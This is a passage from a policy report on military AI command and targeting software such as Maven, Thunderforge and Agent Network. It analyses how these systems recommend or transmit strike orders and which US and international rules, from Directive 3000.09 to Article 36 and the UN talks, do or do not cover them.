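MASH matters for authority as well as speed, because an orchestrator removes the person who carries results from one tool to the next. That person might notice that the first tool has mistaken a fishing boat for a warship, a chance that is lost unless the orchestrator's designers build in a pause. Ohlund still described the final product as advice. An air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber attack, so the software would prepare "the highest quality menu of decisions" for a commander who does. Another officer, Colonel Teina Stallings-Lilly, said that the department was moving beyond simple decision-support systems, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*.

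The July 2026 experiment continued in this direction. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* says the tools automate "target action recommendations" and generate courses of action. Henley's article of the same title adds that the rules of engagement changed during the scenarios while the crew was working. The organisers want to move successful tools onto the classified networks that forces use in war. Henley gave no figures this time for speed or the share of usable plans.

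These trials did not show that the board's one-hour goal can be met. A tool that drafts a strike in under a minute may still fail to coordinate hundreds of flights that share tankers, airspace and radio frequencies. But companies built most of these tools in about two weeks, so the 2025 results are more likely to understate than overstate what a serious programme could now achieve. Checking the plans may be the harder problem, and it gets worse as the software gets faster.

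### Maven, from detection to order

While the Air Force was testing planners, the Pentagon was already using Palantir's Maven Smart System in real operations. Maven grew out of a 2017 project to apply AI to drone video, and it now combines intelligence, planning and targeting on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by a Washington think tank, draws on public demonstrations and Palantir's own documents. In a targeting scenario, Maven works roughly as follows:

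1. Computer-vision models search satellite images or drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts review the labels.
2. A user selects one of the detected targets.
3. An algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets that could strike it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
4. The user picks one and orders the strike from the same screen.
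5. The user watches the result through surveillance feeds.

Maven's role changes during this sequence. It informs the user when it marks a vehicle and recommends when it ranks the aircraft. It then helps assign a task by transmitting the user's order. CSIS describes a person giving that order, so Maven does not execute a strike on its own. That person may be acting on an approval that a commander gave elsewhere.

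Maven has removed a lot of work between the first step and the fourth. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that people had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Much of the removed work was probably copying and reformatting, which didn't protect anyone. Still, a cell of 20 has far fewer people who might question a target, and they have to handle the same flow of targets.

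Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have extended Maven further into planning. Analysts can question the system in ordinary language, and the models can look for patterns across thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. Anthropic's Claude did this work on the classified networks before the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Palantir also supplies a tool for building "agents", programs that carry out multi-step tasks. In a demonstration Palantir published in March 2026, an agent in Maven analysed detections from a drone's sensors and recommended what to do next.

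The war with Iran showed how quickly this could work. According to CSIS, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. This rate does not mean that anyone approved a target in 86 seconds, since many people can work in parallel and may have prepared targets before the war. Senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose the weapons. The same campaign included the strike on a school in Minab.

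Maven has also spread well beyond targeting. In September 2026, Stanley said that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems and was expanding into logistics, readiness, supply and budgets, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The war showed that planners needed to compare operations with a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. The answer to an accounting question, such as whether there are enough missiles for next month, could determine which targets a commander can attack.

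The Pentagon evidently expects to keep Maven. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered it to become a program of record, with its own stable place in the budget. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) described the decision as part of a wider effort to connect sensors with "shooters", the units and machines that fire weapons. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network, according to CSIS.

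### Other command systems

Thunderforge is closer to the board's original idea of a planner. In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, chose Scale AI to lead the project. Thunderforge is meant to help the staffs of large regional commands draft plans and test them in simulations, so it deals with campaigns more than single strikes. It recommends plans, which have no force until a commander adopts them and the staff write the orders.

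The Department of War (2026) went further in its January 2026 AI strategy, which set up seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for battle management and decision support. The strategy describes their range as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*). A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. An agent could contribute to the last part of that sequence by drafting an order for an officer or by sending the order itself. The quoted phrase allows either, so it is not yet clear whether Agent Network's agents will only make recommendations.

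NATO bought its own version of Maven for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. *Project Maven*, an online reference article, dates the agreement to 25 March 2025 and says NATO planned to start using the software within 30 days. In September 2025, the British government announced a separate partnership with Palantir to develop AI for military decision-making and targeting. Buying Maven gives a headquarters access to similar technology but does not determine which functions the staff will use or who may issue an order through it.

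Russia's Svod appears to do less. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, from the Canadian peace research organisation Project Ploughshares, describes it as combining reports and data from drones and other sensors into a shared picture for commanders and front-line units. Its basic function is to inform officers, who then give the orders. Russia reportedly introduced it because officers had often failed to make timely decisions in individual engagements. Svod is also less centralised than the networks the United States has tried to build.

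For each system, the table gives the strongest role these descriptions support. A system would count as executing only if it started an attack without anyone ordering that particular attack.

| System | Strongest role | How its output becomes an order |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | Recommends, and transmits tasks | A user selects a target and a weapon, then orders the strike on screen |
| DASH and MASH tools | Recommend | Battle managers prepare options for a commander with the right authority |
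| Thunderforge | Recommends | A commander adopts a plan and the staff write orders |
| Agent Network | Unsettled | An officer might issue a drafted order, or an agent might send it |
| NATO's Maven | Informs, and probably recommends | Commanders issue orders through the alliance's chain of command |
| Svod | Informs | An officer reads the shared picture and gives an order |

Israel's target-naming systems in Gaza would also go under "recommends". None of the systems clearly belongs under "executes", although the table covers only what governments, companies and reporters have disclosed.

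### How far "mostly at rest" holds

Nearly all of today's command AI is autonomy at rest if we classify it by where the software runs. Some of it barely counts as autonomy under the board's strict definition, because neither a program that draws a box around a truck nor a shared map composes courses of action. The DASH planners, which draft whole plans, come much closer to meeting it.

The description fits less well for whole systems, the level at which the board said autonomy belongs. Stanley told a conference in September 2026 that he wanted a "golden thread" of data running from sensors through decisions to action, according to Defense One. Satellites and drones are at one end of that thread, and aircraft and missiles are at the other. Calling the middle "at rest" is accurate, but it leaves out the weapons to which the middle is connected.

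Some command AI is already connected to machines. During an exercise called Operation Lethal Eagle, Northrop Grumman demonstrated that its Lumberjack drone could detect targets autonomously through Maven, according to a DefenseScoop photo caption. This connects command software to a machine's search for targets, but it does not establish that Maven chose the drone's route or told it to attack. The January 2026 strategy also includes Agent Network alongside Swarm Forge, a competition to find new ways of fighting with AI. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office illustrates Swarm Forge with a drone swarm, but the two projects are separate, and including both in the strategy does not mean that the agents will command the swarms.

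The type of weapon makes a large difference to how much human involvement remains after an order. If a Maven user orders a strike by a crewed aircraft, the crew still have to plan the flight and may notice that something is wrong. But the user's order could be the last human step if the weapon is a drone that takes its tasks directly from the network. If the user had also accepted the software's top-ranked target and drone, a person would still have ordered the strike, but the software would have proposed almost everything in the order.

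## Which rules cover weapons but not command software?

When a Maven user orders a strike on a target that software found and ranked, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, applies at most to the missile, not to the software. Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's second-ranking official, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It binds every part of the Pentagon, but the department's leaders can rewrite it because it is an internal order, not a statute.

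The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the one to go by. In June, Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or restricted commanders' judgement over the use of force.

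The memorandum describes the aim of the update as "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command". Since that phrase covers more than weapons, the Pentagon could use the update to extend the rules to command software, but the memorandum does not require it to.

### Directive 3000.09, clause by clause

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems from design and purchase through to use in war. The force they apply need not be lethal or even physical, so a jammer could count. The directive then excludes seven things:

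- cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms, including autonomous ones
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides manually
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

The last exclusion exempts most command software, including Thunderforge and the Air Force's experimental planners. The cyberspace exclusion would exempt the Defense Science Board's automated cyber-response project. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, defended this exclusion in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). He said that several other policies already governed cyber systems and the department saw no need for another requirement. That may be right, but the Pentagon's best-known rule on autonomy still doesn't cover cyber software that has full authority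 to act.

The directive separates weapons from everything else, so its exclusions do not match the board's distinction between rest and motion. It also leaves out much autonomy in motion, such as unarmed surveillance drones and warehouse robots. The board's offensive sea-mining project could be covered or excluded, because it is arguably both an autonomous weapon, which the directive covers, and a mine, which it excludes.

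Its definitions depend on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Systems that an operator supervises and can override also count as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not, so an officer who sends a missile to find and hit any tank of a certain model has left the selection to the weapon.

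The drafters considered target recommendation. A weapon can use autonomy to find and identify potential targets, alert an operator to them, prioritise selected targets and time the shot, and still count as semi-autonomous, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets. The drafters did not extend any of this to software outside a weapon system.

Whether the directive covers command software then depends on what a weapon system includes. The directive uses the definition in the Pentagon's military dictionary, which covers one or more weapons and the related equipment, services and personnel needed for self-sufficiency. An air defence battery's fire-control computer is clearly part of the weapon system, because the battery cannot work without it. Maven probably is not in most uses, because a crewed aircraft could attack the same target on an order given by telephone.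 The answer is less clear for a drone that takes its tasks only from the network. The table shows how the duties change for a program that ranks targets, even if its code stays the same.

| Where the ranking program runs | Class under the directive | Duties under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| On a headquarters server, producing a list for staff | Not a weapon system | None |
| Inside a weapon system whose operator selects the target | Semi-autonomous | Testing, operator training, understandable controls and legal review |
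| Inside a weapon system that selects and engages by itself | Autonomous | The same, plus two senior reviews unless an exemption applies |

The distinction makes some sense because there are usually more human steps between a headquarters list and a strike. But the exclusion applies regardless of how many steps there are or how carefully people carry them out.

### Senior review and testing

The best-known part of the directive is its senior review. Before a new autonomous weapon enters formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. It needs a second approval before forces receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering.

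At the development stage, the reviewers look mainly at the design and the plans. They check that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each shot. The weapon must also finish an attack within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask for more input, and its design must account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, the reviewers want test evidence, including proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the system if it behaves in unintended ways. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, mission or surroundings change substantially.

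Many weapons are exempt from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles, when the attacks are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Patriot's automatic mode would normally fit the exemption for supervised systems. Other exemptions cover supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles and non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

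The senior review did not cover command software, but it isn't clear how often weapons have gone through it. Human Rights Watch (2023) quoted a congressional research report from 2019, seven years after the review was created, that "no weapon system is known to have gone through" it. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether that had changed, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems. Secret reviews may have taken place, and the prospect of a review may have deterred developers from some designs.

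The testing duties are probably a larger loss. They apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, whichever purchasing route the Pentagon chooses. Engineers must test the weapons in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, and look for behaviour nobody anticipated. After a software change, they must confirm that critical safety features still work. The responsible service must watch for changes in the system's surroundings that call for more testing, and certify that operators are properly trained.

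These duties would suit software that recommends targets. Suppose engineers train an image-recognition model on desert terrain and a headquarters then uses it over a city. If the model were part of a weapon system, that change should lead the service to consider new tests. The directive does not require this for a headquarters program. Such a program may still be tested, because the Pentagon's general purchasing rules call for software testing. But those rules also cover payroll systems, whereas the directive ties the amount of testing to the damage an unintended attack could do.

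### Is a recommendation a "means or method of warfare"?

A second check on new weapons comes from treaty law. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". In this weapon review, a lawyer might ask whether a munition causes unnecessary suffering, or whether its users can aim it at military targets.

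The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, but it reviews weapons under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 repeats this duty for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and requires the reviews to cover all applicable domestic and international law, especially the law of war. No international body checks states' Article 36 reviews, and states rarely publish them.

Article 36 indisputably covers an armed drone, but lawyers disagree about whether it also covers a program that recommends to an officer where to send the drone. Those who think it does argue that the treaty names means and methods as well as weapons, so the extra words should add something. A method is a way of fighting, and a force that attacks people because software has ranked them is arguably using a new one. These lawyers also cite the article's purpose, which is to catch unlawful effects before a force causes them.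 Software that systematically mistakes a group of civilians for fighters could cause more unlawful attacks than a faulty missile, and reviewing the missile would not reveal the software's error.

The opposing argument is that a means of warfare inflicts harm, whereas advisory software supplies information. Armies have long used maps, radar and intelligence files to choose targets without putting every new filing system through a weapon review. If influencing an attack were enough to require a review, the duty would have no clear limit, since Maven now covers logistics and budgets. A decision-support system is also difficult to judge in isolation, because the same list of buildings could lead to a lawful or unlawful attack depending on what the officer does with it, and the law already regulates the officer.

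Lawyers can decide which programs to review by asking how directly a program's output determines whom a force attacks, which addresses the serious worry that reviews would have no stopping point. A program that nominates and ranks individual targets is much closer to a weapon than one that forecasts fuel needs. Software review also has a precedent in a 2011 US Air Force instruction that required legal reviews of cyber capabilities as well as weapons. The instruction covered tools that cause effects themselves, so it does not settle whether software that only gives advice must be reviewed, but it shows that military lawyers can review code.

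Because of this dispute, each party to the protocol decides for itself whether to review its targeting software. One may do so as a precaution or because it thinks it must, and another may decline without clearly breaking the treaty. The duty to review is clearer when the software is an integral part of a weapon, because a competent review of the weapon would have to include it.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

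States have spent more than a decade discussing lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This treaty has 128 parties and bans or restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). Because the convention is about weapons, the talks were always likely to leave out software that only advises.

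The draft definition under discussion in March 2026 covered systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention, according to ThePrint. A program that recommends targets may identify them and help select them, but it does not engage them, and a person intervenes before the attack. The program therefore falls outside the definition, even if that person has not read the screen carefully.

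The group of government experts adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, although the United States and Russia had opposed parts of the process so strongly that diplomats doubted it would agree on anything. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) said the report defined the weapons, though states had not yet made it public. According to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the report at a preparatory meeting the following week. He listed a description of the weapons, a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, and provisions on accountability, but did not mention decision-support systems.

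The consensus was weak. Austria told the same meeting that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been removed. It wanted states to start negotiating a protocol. Russia welcomed the report but saw no reason for new restrictions. It accepted that people should control these weapons, as long as each state could choose how.

The convention's review conference then ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026. Its chair, Julien Thöni, said the parties had agreed to start drafting an instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). But The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reported that around 100 countries had backed legally binding rules and that opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel had weakened the result. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks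 on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) found "no firm commitment" in it. Autonomous weapons therefore still have no treaty of their own, though states roughly agree on the subject and have a two-year plan to draft an instrument.

### The wider UN discussion

Command software comes up in separate UN talks that are at an earlier stage. General Assembly resolution 79/239, from December 2024, concerns military AI as a whole. It affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, focusing on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. States had a practical reason to keep the subjects apart, since the weapons talks need consensus and adding every military use of AI would probably have stalled them.

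A year later the UN General Assembly passed two resolutions with different aims, neither of them binding on states. In resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it called on the convention's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Resolution 80/58, on military AI generally, led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, where delegates could discuss decision-support systems directly but had no mandate to negotiate rules.

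Civilian law does not cover command software either. The European Union's AI Act, the most extensive law on AI so far, exempts systems that member states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption leaves both drones and planning software to military rules.

### Rules that do reach command software

The law of war is already binding, whatever tools a military uses. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and take precautions. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. States outside the protocol must follow similar customary rules, although they disagree about some details.

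These duties fall on people, not programs. An officer who orders a strike on a software-ranked target without a feasible check may break the law, and the software's recommendation would be a poor defence. It is harder to derive a duty for engineers from these rules. A force that relies on an untested program has arguably not done everything feasible, but the treaty sets no testing standard or acceptable error rate. Article 57 also applies to each attack individually, whereas a fault in targeting software can affect thousands of attacks before anyone notices the pattern.

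The Pentagon's AI principles, which the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020, apply to both combat and non-combat uses. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. For a program that recommends targets, the last three mean that staff should understand how it works and be able to audit its data sources, engineers should test it for its defined uses throughout its life, and someone should be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The principles are binding as internal policy, but their broad wording gives officials wide discretion, and no panel has to review command software against them before approving it, as senior reviewers must for some weapons.

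The Pentagon has not clearly withdrawn the principles, and the 2023 directive still incorporates them, but their future is less certain. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered a new policy under which companies must let the Pentagon use their AI models for "any lawful use". Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* read this as a sign that earlier restraints would be reassessed. The order also affects the restrictions that suppliers could previously write into their contracts, as Anthropic tried to do for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Once lawfulness is the only limit, it matters more that so little law deals specifically with command software.

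The June 2026 memorandum imposes wider duties, requiring all AI that national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to be tested and evaluated. Controllable means people can monitor and correct the system, and steerable means they can shape its internal behaviour towards given objectives. The memorandum binds the agencies, but it creates no right that anyone could enforce in court. It called for a new policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days and standard testing methods within 120. Both deadlines have passed, but some results may be classified, so it is hard to tell how much has changed for software like Maven.

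The same memorandum also rescinded National Security Memorandum-25, about 20 months after President Biden signed it in October 2024, along with its "associated guidance". That guidance presumably includes the framework published with the 2024 memorandum, which barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight of the results by trained staff. This binding policy was probably the closest the United States had come to a rule written for advisory software in the targeting cycle.

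Section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, which is in force, also requires the Pentagon to set up a team to assess and oversee AI models. By June 2027, the team must produce a common framework covering matters such as performance, testing and security, with assessments of major systems to follow. Because the section defines its scope by model rather than by weapon, it can cover a language model that drafts courses of action. But Congress left the standards to the Pentagon, and assessing a model is not the same as assessing how a headquarters uses it under pressure.

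### Nuclear command, voluntary promises and Britain

Rules for nuclear weapons cover earlier stages of the decision than rules for other weapons do. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US promised to keep a person in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" includes the work of warning and advisory software. The 2024 framework repeated the promise but presumably lapsed in June 2026. The 2022 review is an earlier administration's policy, so it is doubtful how far it still binds anyone.

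Congress put a narrower version into the defence authorisation act for 2025. Section 1638 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. The section is in force, but it only states a policy and includes no procedure for enforcing it. It also applies more clearly to carrying out the decision than to the advice behind it. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that was a political commitment that neither country can enforce.

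The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy comes closer than any other international text to treating weapons and command software alike. The United States launched it in February 2023 and issued the final version that November, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The State Department said it covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Endorsing states should take steps such as legal reviews to keep their military AI lawful, and senior officials should oversee uses with serious consequences. States should also test AI throughout its life and train staff to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The declaration is not legally binding.

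Britain has a binding internal rule with similar reach. The Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024, and it applies to AI across British defence whether or not the system is a weapon. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks from the start. Britain is also a party to Additional Protocol I, so it must review its weapons under Article 36. The publication would cover a British targeting program even if ministry lawyers decided it was not a means of warfare.

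### Where the gaps are

The table is current as of early December 2026. "In motion" here means armed systems, because many of the weapons rules do not cover unarmed robots.

| Rule | Force and status | Armed systems in motion | Command software at rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding policy; in force, rewrite ordered | Covered, with exemptions from senior review | Covered only as part of a weapon system |
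| Article 36 weapon reviews | Binding on treaty parties; in force | Covered | Disputed |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No rules yet; drafting over two years | The subject of the talks | Outside the March 2026 draft definition |
| UN resolutions on military AI | Voluntary; discussion continues | Mostly left to the weapons talks | Covered |
| General law of war | Binding; in force | Covered through its users | Covered through its users |
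| Pentagon AI principles | Binding policy; in force, future uncertain | Covered | Covered |
| June 2026 memorandum | Binding policy; in force | Covered | Covered |
| 2024 national security AI framework | Was binding; apparently rescinded in June 2026 | Directive 3000.09 was the main rule | Casualty estimates covered until then |
| Section 1533 | Binding law; in force, framework due in 2027 | AI models covered | AI models covered |
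| Political Declaration | Voluntary; still open | Covered | Covered |
| US nuclear policy, section 1638 | Policy in law; in force | Covered | Covered for carrying out decisions, less clearly for advice |
| JSP 936 | Binding British policy; in force | Covered | Covered |

The legal gap between autonomous weapons and command software is narrower than campaigns about killer robots might suggest, because little law deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The main difference is in Article 36, which clearly covers weapons but may or may not cover a program that recommends targets. The gap would widen if the drafting that states agreed to in November produced a binding treaty with the March definition.

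American policy has the larger gap. Directive 3000.09 requires adversarial testing, retesting after changes and a legal review for a missile with an onboard target-ranking program, but none of its duties apply when a headquarters uses the same program. The principles and the June memorandum require testing in general terms, but neither contains duties as detailed as the directive's.

The basic law of war applies to every attack in the same way, so it leaves no gap between weapons and command software. Britain's JSP 936 leaves little gap either, though a British officer and an American officer could use the same Maven screen under different internal rules.

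## Has public and political attention stayed on weapons?

In 2016, the Defense Science Board observed that scepticism about autonomy was "almost wholly focused on the use of autonomous weapons systems". The board worried that a backlash against these weapons would also slow harmless uses of autonomy. It therefore told three senior officials, including the Pentagon's head of public affairs, to "anticipate cultural objections to the use of autonomy". Every autonomous programme, at rest or in motion, would need regular public engagement and a communications plan explaining its safeguards, such as audit trails. The board suggested starting from the Army's experience of talking to the public about destroying chemical weapons.

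This advice was meant to build public confidence, and the board did not suggest that planning software might also deserve scepticism.

### What the early campaigners opposed

The board probably had two groups of critics in mind. In 2013, Human Rights Watch and other organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Speaking for Human Rights Watch in Geneva, Bonnie Docherty told diplomats in her *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Informal Meeting of Experts* (2014) that fully autonomous weapons would create an accountability gap. A court could presumably convict someone who deliberately used such a weapon to commit a crime, but she seriously doubted that anyone could be held to account for what the weapon did by itself.

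The other critics were AI researchers. In July 2015, a month before the board finished gathering evidence, they called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons in an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. Their definition was close to the Pentagon's and excluded remotely piloted drones if people make all the targeting decisions. Like the board, they feared a backlash, because they thought AI weapons could turn the public against AI in general.

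Both arguments depend on the absence of a person. If an officer orders a strike after reading a software-ranked list, there is someone to prosecute, and the strike does not meet the letter's definition. The UN talks on autonomous weapons also gave the campaigners regular meetings and a treaty to demand.

One large early protest about software at rest came in 2018, when thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Maven's original drone-video project, and Google decided not to renew the contract. But the protest was mainly about whether Google should work for the military at all, and it didn't lead to a lasting campaign about decision-support systems.

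### How targeting software became controversial

That changed with the war in Gaza. In late 2023 and spring 2024, *+972 Magazine* and *The Guardian* reported that Israel was using software to mark buildings and people as targets. By June 2025, Blanchard and Bruun's comparison for SIPRI (2025) referred to "growing attention" to decision-support systems. The war with Iran then drew American attention to the subject, because US forces were using Maven when they struck the school in Minab.

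Human Rights Watch's demands show how recent the change is. In April 2026, a speaker for the organisation told an Irish parliamentary committee that it was time for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which was essentially the campaign's old demand (*Opening Statement to Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Less than two months later, the organisation's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions", and for governments to disclose what part AI plays in their use of force. Stop Killer Robots, which now has more than 300 member organisations, made the same call.

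Some of the difference arises because the June document was written for the UN exchanges on military AI outside the weapons talks, where decision-support systems were on the agenda. Human Rights Watch had added a demand without dropping its call for the treaty. Still, the moratorium would presumably stop an officer from relying on Maven's ranking of targets, which the 2015 letter would have allowed.

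More than 200 human rights groups and advocates went further on 15 June. CounterVortex's *Rights groups call to end AI in warfare* reports that they demanded an immediate halt to AI in military "kill chains" and argued that having a human in the loop could not prevent the lethal consequences of faster targeting. They also wanted binding obligations on technology companies, according to Gadget Review's *200 Groups Demand Ban on AI in Military Kill Chains*. Many of the critics who in 2015 thought a human decision made a strike acceptable no longer do, which is a bigger change than objecting to another type of system.

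Some organisations have tried to explain the software to people who have never heard of it. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which the civilian-harm monitor Airwars made with the AI Now Institute, takes readers through a fictional attack in six stages, with the strike as the fifth. Long before the strike, algorithms scan satellite images and mark twelve sites as potential targets within a month.

Armed forces had been open about the importance of this kind of software. A post on an International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) blog points out that American, British and NATO strategies had identified data, rather than robotics or lethal autonomy, as the critical enabler of the coming decade. Campaigners who concentrated on robots were therefore overlooking what the strategists considered most important, although an autonomous weapon could still be more dangerous than the software in a particular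 attack.

Weapons have also continued to get plenty of attention. In April 2026, Hegseth told a House committee about a planned new command, and Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* covered the plan as a story about autonomous weapons. At a Senate hearing at the end of the month, he said AI's advantages applied to "domain awareness, targeting cycles, you name it", according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). These examples show that software is now part of the debate, but without a count of articles or speeches, they can't settle whether software gets as much attention as weapons do.

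### The September hearing and the defence bill

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI and human rights. Its notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), mentioned decision-support systems before "autonomous targeting tools" and asked witnesses to discuss gaps in governance and what policymakers could do about them.

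The commission listed five witnesses:

- Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA
- Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance
- Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch
- Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston's Applied Ethics Center

They warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control over decisions made with AI, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Brown's organisation had already published its demand for a moratorium and more disclosure. The list included nobody from the Pentagon or from a company that builds targeting software, so the people best placed to explain how Maven works were not there to answer questions.

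The commission can publicise a problem but cannot pass or amend bills. The armed services committees can, through the annual defence authorisation bill, and the appeals they received in 2026 varied in scope. In June, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) complained that federal law does not clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing a person without real human control. The letter focused on weapons, although command software had become notorious in a war then three months old. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* asked for safeguards on AI-enabled military capabilities in general.

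Legal commentators have written about targeting more directly. In July, *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) credited members of Congress with taking steps to regulate military AI, but found important gaps in the protection of civilians. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what members should ask Pentagon officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Such questions are useful, but they are an early stage of oversight and do not require anyone to test a program differently.

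The Pentagon's capacity to oversee AI has also lagged behind public interest in it. In 2022, the Pentagon assigned one office to oversee responsible use of AI. By February 2026, the month the war with Iran began, the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to a Government Accountability Office audit reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The shortage affects oversight of both weapons and command software.

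### Where Anthropic drew its line

In a contract dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on its "any lawful use" policy. Anthropic's limit on weapons covered only those with no human involvement, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

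On 27 February, Hegseth directed officials to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". He quickly signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI, which accepted that policy. The war with Iran began the next day, when Maven reportedly still included Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played at Minab, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

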